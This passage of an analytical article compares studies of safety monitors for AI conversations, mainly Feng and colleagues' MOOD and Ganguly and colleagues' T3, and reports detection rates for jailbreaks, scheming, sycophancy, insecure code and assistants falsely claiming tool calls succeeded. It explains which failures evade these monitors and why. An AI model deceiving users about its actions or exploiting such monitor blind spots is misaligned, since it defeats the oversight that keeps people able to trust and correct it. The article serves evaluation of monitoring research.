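The perplexity detector is a language model trained to predict those conversations token by token, where a token is a word or part of a word. Perplexity measures how badly it predicts a new one. For a conversation of $N$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_N$, the usual definition is

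$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\Big(-\frac1N \sum_{t=1}^{N} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})\Big).$$

If every token gets a probability of 1/2, the perplexity is 2. Less predictable text gets a higher value.

The Mahalanobis detector works as it does for images, except that it fits one Gaussian to all the safe conversations. The feature vector is the guard model's last-layer activations at the final token of the conversation. The model processes text from left to right, so only the final position has access to the whole conversation.

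The two kinds of score have different scales. Mahalanobis distances typically lie between 50 and 100, while the guard model's logits are much smaller. The combined score is a weighted sum:

$$S(x) = S_{\text{guard}}(x) + \lambda\, S_{\text{OOD}}(x).$$

Suppose $\lambda = 0.1$ and the alarm threshold is 5. A conversation with a guard logit of −2 and a distance of 60 scores 4 and passes. With a distance of 80, it scores 6 and sets off the alarm. The researchers choose $\lambda$ without looking at any OOD failures, by taking the largest value that doesn't reduce the monitor's recall on unsafe conversations of the familiar kind. When they use both detectors, $S_{\text{OOD}}$ is the average of the two normalised scores.

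The threshold is set so that the monitor flags 1% of 2,160 safe in-distribution conversations, or about 22. The result for each test set is the recall, which is the share of its unsafe conversations that the monitor flags. A monitor that flagged 1% of conversations at random would get a recall of 1%.

### Most of the gain is on failures the guard model already half catches

The main results use Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google with 9 billion parameters. All numbers are percentages, and the last row is calculated from the seven rows of held-out failures.

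| Test set | Guard alone | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar unsafe (ID) | 90.8 | 91.1 | 91.3 | 91.1 |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3 | 61.1 | 64.7 | 70.0 |
| Missing tools | 0.6 | 0.1 | 2.7 | 0.7 |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8 | 0.1 | 8.5 | 2.2 |
| Insecure code | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Scheming | 37.1 | 45.7 | 47.7 | 51.4 |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9 | 58.6 | 53.8 | 59.9 |
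| Controlling | 82.7 | 88.1 | 87.8 | 89.7 |
| Published average | 38.8 | 43.1 | 44.8 | 45.7 |
| Average of the seven OOD sets | 31.3 | 36.3 | 38.1 | 39.2 |

The published average recall rises from 38.8% to 45.7% with both detectors, but it includes the familiar unsafe conversations. These aren't OOD, and the way the researchers choose $\lambda$ prevents recall on them from falling. Over the seven OOD sets alone, recall rises from 31.3% to 39.2%. This gain is slightly larger, but the monitor still misses about three in five of the failures it was built to catch.

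As with images, the average doesn't show how uneven the gain is across datasets. Nearly all of it comes from jailbreaks, scheming, sycophancy and controlling responses, and the guard model already caught between 37% and 83% of those. On the two function-calling sets and insecure code, recall averages 1.1% without the detectors and 1.2% with them, about what random flagging would achieve.

Feng and colleagues introduce their method with a diagram of an OOD detector catching one of these cases, an assistant that says it has added a task to a to-do list although the function had returned an error. But in the tests, adding the Mahalanobis detector raised recall on that kind of failure to 2.7%, and adding both detectors raised it to only 0.7%.

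The size of the gain also depends on the threshold. At a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, the published average is 33.7% for the guard model and 35.5% with both detectors, a gain of less than two points. At 2%, the Mahalanobis combination gets 56.3%, compared with 44.1% for the guard model. The table with these results differs slightly from the main one at 1% (44.8% and 45.7%, respectively, with both detectors), so differences of about a point shouldn't carry much weight.

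The Mahalanobis detector's performance also depends heavily on which activations it uses. The researchers tried six versions, taking activations from either the guard model or the original pre-trained model, at the last token or pooled over all tokens in one of two ways. The version in the table reached 44.8%, while the other five reached between 39.3% and 40.6%, barely above the guard model alone. The researchers compared the versions on the OOD test sets. If they also used those sets to choose the best version, the 44.8% is somewhat too high, for the same reason as with image detectors tuned on their test data. They might have picked the same version without the OOD sets, because it also had the highest recall on familiar unsafe conversations, though only by one or two conversations.

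An ensemble did no better than a single model. Feng and colleagues trained five guard models and used the highest of their scores, hoping the models would disagree about unfamiliar conversations. The average fell to 37.1% because the models' outputs were highly correlated.

### Why some failures stay hidden

Perplexity is an average over the whole conversation, so a few strange tokens have little effect on it. Suppose a conversation has 500 tokens and the language model normally gives each one a probability of 1/2. If ten tokens that contain a lie get a probability of only 0.01, the perplexity rises from 2 to 2.16. If 150 flattering tokens get a probability of 0.1, it rises to 3.24. Feng and colleagues found this pattern when they looked at the perplexity of individual tokens, with many surprising tokens in sycophantic responses and very few in deceptive function calls.

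The perplexity detector reduced recall on hidden tool use from 2.8% to 0.1%, well below random flagging, and dilution doesn't explain this. Function calls follow a rigid format with repeated names and brackets, so they are probably easier to predict than ordinary conversation. If so, they resemble the flat, single-colour images to which generative models give high likelihoods.

The other part of their diagnosis is that familiar and unfamiliar inputs can share activations. They plotted the main directions of variation in the activations of a guard model based on Qwen2.5 32B, an open model from Alibaba. Familiar conversations lay mostly along a line from safe to unsafe. The sycophantic and controlling responses lay along the same line, so the Mahalanobis detector could add little there, as with the dogs that got the same features as cats.

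The function calls and insecure code lay far from this line. The Mahalanobis detector raised recall on insecure code from 0% to 3.2%, and on jailbreaks from 32.0% to 54.2%. Feng and colleagues say the detector helped most on the function calls and insecure code, but this is true only of the relative change, which is infinite for insecure code because recall started at 0%. The detector still missed nearly all the conversations that looked most unusual in the plot.

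One possible reason is that differences in the few plotted directions get lost among thousands of others, as in the earlier example with 512 features. Another is that the method uses a weighted sum. Its stated aim is to flag a conversation that looks unsafe *or* unfamiliar, but in a sum, a very low guard logit can outweigh a high OOD score. In the example with $\lambda = 0.1$, a distance of 80 sets off the alarm when the guard logit is −2, but when the logit is −6, the score is 2 and the conversation passes. If the guard model has learned that function calls are safe, it may well give the deceptive ones very low logits.

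Scores for the OOD detectors alone would show which explanation is right, but the published tables only include combinations. Giving the guard model and the detector separate thresholds, for example by allowing each half of the permitted false alarms, would prevent the guard model's score from cancelling out the detector's. But it would also lower recall on failures that both score as only slightly suspicious.

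### Harmless conversations in Swahili

The 1% false-alarm rate applies only to conversations like those in training. To test harmless but unusual text, Feng and colleagues machine-translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili and kept the same thresholds.

| Monitor | Published average recall | Swahili conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Guard alone | 38.8% | 0.0% |
| Guard with perplexity | 43.1% | 10.9% |
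| Guard with Mahalanobis | 44.8% | 98.4% |
| Guard with both | 45.7% | 97.8% |
| Guard with Mahalanobis, 20 Swahili examples added | 44.8% | 7.6% |

The Mahalanobis combination flags almost every harmless Swahili conversation but misses over 98% of the insecure code, so how unusual it rates an input has little to do with how dangerous the input is. If 2% of an operator's harmless traffic were in languages it flags as often as Swahili, that traffic would produce about two thirds of the false alarms.

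Adding 20 harmless Swahili examples to the detector's training data reduced the false-alarm rate to 7.6% without lowering recall. It may seem odd that 20 examples among tens of thousands make such a difference, but it follows from how the Mahalanobis distance works. Suppose there are $n$ safe conversations with variance 1 in some direction, and Swahili conversations lie at a distance $D$ in that direction. Before the change, they add $D^2$ to the squared Mahalanobis distance, which can be enormous. Adding $k$ of them to the training data raises the variance to about $1 + kD^2/n$, so the addition becomes

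$$\frac{D^2}{1 + kD^2/n} < \frac{n}{k}.$$

With $n = 40{,}000$ and $k = 20$, the addition to the squared distance is less than 2,000 however large $D$ is. A conversation whose distance would otherwise be 60 therefore has a distance of at most about 75, which is within the usual range. Real Swahili conversations also differ from one another in other directions, which may be why some still set off the alarm.

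The fix is easy to apply, but somebody has to notice each harmless group, check it and add examples. The limit of $n/k$ also applies to unsafe Swahili conversations, so the fix makes them less unusual too. The monitor then depends more on the guard model to catch them, and the Swahili test set can't show how well that works because it contains no unsafe conversations.

Feng and colleagues also tested a milder alternative. They had an instruction-tuned model, one trained to follow written requests, read each conversation and estimate how certain it was about whether the assistant had behaved acceptably. Combining this uncertainty score with the guard model gave an average recall of 41.2% and flagged only 1.1% of the Swahili conversations. An operator with users in many countries might reasonably prefer this combination to the one with the highest recall.

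### Larger models and more varied training data

A larger guard model might make OOD detection unnecessary. The table shows the published averages for two families of models. These averages include the familiar unsafe conversations.

| Underlying model | Guard alone | With both detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 29.3% | 36.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 32.0% | 38.8% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 36.0% | 43.5% |
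| Gemma 2 2B | 29.5% | 34.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 38.8% | 45.7% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 40.4% | 40.8% |

Feng and colleagues emphasise that the smallest Qwen model with OOD detectors slightly outperforms a guard model more than 20 times its size. However, the smallest Gemma model with detectors scores four points lower than the 9B guard model and almost six points lower than the 27B one.

The detectors also add only 0.4 points to the largest Gemma model. The researchers suspect that this model needed different training settings, since they used the same ones for every size. The rule for choosing $\lambda$ may also be a cause. With both detectors, recall on every test set stays within about two points of the guard model's, which suggests that $\lambda$ was close to zero. The Mahalanobis detector alone does better on this model, with 43.0%. Recall grows with size in the Qwen family, but the Gemma results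 make it risky to assume that the combination will keep improving in the much larger models that companies deploy.

More varied training data might also help monitors catch unfamiliar failures. To test this, the researchers trained Gemma 2 9B guard models on the original data plus six of the seven failures and tested each model on the one left out. Some of the failures resemble one another, so a model could do well because it had trained on a single similar failure. The researchers therefore also trained models with only one extra failure each and counted the test conversations that at least one of them caught. If the model trained on all six catches more than this "union", the variety itself must have helped.

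| Test set | Original guard | Guard with both detectors | Union of single additions | Trained on all six others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 70.0% | 68.6% | 61.2% |
| Missing tools | 0.6% | 0.7% | 28.4% | 30.7% |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8% | 2.2% | 23.5% | 40.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 1.9% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 51.4% | 58.4% | 81.6% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 59.9% | 58.8% | 58.2% |
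| Controlling | 82.7% | 89.7% | 90.7% | 88.5% |

Training on all six clearly beats the union for scheming and hidden tool use but not for most of the others. Feng and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't rely on varied data alone. The results are just as uneven with other underlying models, though detection of scheming improves every time.

The union and the single model trained on all six are hard to compare fairly on varied data. Each of the union's six models flags 1% of safe conversations, so together they may flag up to 6%, while the single model flags 1%. Flagging more conversations probably also gives the union some extra recall.

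For a developer with a limited budget, the more important comparison in the table is between training on other failures and adding OOD detectors. Averaged over the seven sets, recall is 51.8% with training on the six other failures and 39.2% with both OOD detectors added. Part of the difference comes from the two function-calling sets, because training on one helps the model detect the other. Without them, the averages are 58.3% and 54.3%, and the remaining gap is entirely due to scheming. The OOD detectors did better on jailbreaks and slightly better on sycophantic and controlling responses. They also need no new examples of unsafe behaviour, so it makes sense to use both approaches, but the results don't support replacing failure collection with OOD detection.

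### Modelling only safe text

Ganguly and colleagues go further in *Trust The Typical* and use no examples of harm. Their detector, T3, learns only from safe prompts and flags whatever differs too much from them. It was originally a method for images.

T3 uses three embedding models, each of which converts a prompt into a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. For each model, it compares the new prompt with a reference set of safe prompts. It draws a ball around every safe prompt that reaches to its $k$-th nearest safe neighbour, and records whether any ball contains the new prompt ("precision") and how many do ("density"). It also draws a ball around the new prompt that reaches to its $k$-th nearest neighbour *among the other prompts being tested*, and records whether that ball contains any safe reference prompt ("coverage") and what share of them it contains ("recall",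 in a different sense from the one above). T3 then scores the resulting 12 numbers with a density model or a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around ordinary data, trained on the same numbers for safe prompts.

The table compares two versions of T3 with DuoGuard, a conventional guard model, on several sets of harmful prompts. The numbers are AUROCs.

| Test set | T3, one-class SVM | T3, density model | DuoGuard |
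|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval (offensive posts) | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| AdvBench | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.82 |
| OR-Bench | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| BeaverTails | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| XSTest | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.84 |

The excellent result on OffensEval may reflect where the text came from rather than whether it was harmful. The harmful examples come from that dataset, but the safe ones come from collections of chatbot instructions. A detector could separate them by telling social-media posts from instructions, much as an image detector can separate MNIST from CIFAR-10 by colour. To rule this out, a tester would need harmless posts from the same source.

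OR-Bench comes closer to such a test, because its safe prompts are ones that models tend to refuse by mistake, and T3 was trained on other safe prompts from the same benchmark. T3's AUROC there is 0.934 and DuoGuard's is 0.931, so T3's large lead shrinks to 0.003. T3's result is still impressive, because it used no harmful training examples.

The multilingual results have a similar gap. Ganguly and colleagues describe a model trained only on safe English text that detects harmful prompts almost equally well in more than 14 languages. If the safe test prompts are also in English, a detector that flagged all non-English text would do just as well on the other languages. MOOD's Swahili test makes this a practical concern, and the natural check would be to test the model on harmless prompts in each language.

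T3's published FPR95 values also don't seem to be the false-alarm rates that the paper's text defines. On OR-Bench, the density version's value is 22.17%, which matches 133 of the 600 harmful test prompts but no whole number of the 1,500 safe ones. On another set, with 46 jailbreaks and 250 safe prompts, the value is 4.35%, which matches 2 of the jailbreaks but no whole number of the safe prompts. The published values are therefore probably miss rates at a 5% false-alarm rate, as in most image papers. If so, the 2.0% on OffensEval discussed earlier is the share of offensive posts that T3 misses, not the share of safe prompts it flags.

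A more practical concern is that a prompt's score depends on the other prompts in the batch T3 is testing. Suppose a harmful prompt lies 0.3 away from several others like it and 0.6 away from the nearest safe prompts. In a benchmark with hundreds of harmful prompts, its $k$-th neighbour is another harmful prompt, so the ball around it is small and contains nothing safe. If it is the only harmful prompt in the batch, its neighbours are all safe, so the ball extends past 0.6 and probably contains safe reference prompts too, which makes the prompt look more typical.

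When Ganguly and colleagues removed the comparison with other test prompts from their method, its FPR95 on four test sets rose from at most 1.6% to between 21% and 35%. The higher figures may be more realistic for a monitor that receives harmful prompts one at a time.

They also report that every method, including T3, fails on HH-RLHF, a dataset of response pairs in which people preferred one response to the other. With the preferred responses as safe data and the rejected ones as OOD, every method had an AUROC of about 0.5. They explain that the preferred responses already contain a lot of toxic text and that the two responses in a pair can differ by a single word. They conclude that T3 needs carefully chosen safe data. Yet the paper's appendix lists HH-RLHF as a quarter of the "safe" data in the toxicity tests, while the main text omits it when describing that data.

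### What each result supports

MOOD gives better evidence about unfamiliar failures, because the researchers controlled what the monitors were trained on and drew the safe test conversations from the same source as the training data. In three of its seven sets, the prompts also come from that source, so a monitor can't succeed by recognising where a prompt came from. However, its monitors were trained on far fewer kinds of failure than a commercial guard model, so the recall figures are weak evidence of how any deployed system would perform. MOOD is also a preprint from May 2026 and doesn't seem to have been independently replicated yet.

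*Trust The Typical* (Ganguly et al., ICLR 2026) supports the claim that a detector with no harmful training examples can match or beat guard models when harmful prompts look clearly different from safe ones, but it isn't evidence that they usually do. When the researchers applied the ordinary Mahalanobis distance to general-purpose embeddings, its AUROC was 0.27 on AdvBench and 0.23 on XSTest, so the harmful requests usually looked more typical than the safe ones. In MOOD, the same distance helped with jailbreaks when applied to features from a guard model, which had learned about harm from labelled examples.

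T3's accuracy tests also mostly cover prompts, although the software can check a model's output as it is generated. Tint, in *PROOD*, criticises OOD detectors for judging prompts in isolation and proposes scoring the response as well. Scoring the response is essential for detecting MOOD's scheming, sycophantic and controlling conversations, because their prompts come from the same source as those in ordinary safe conversations and a detector that reads only the prompt cannot tell them apart.
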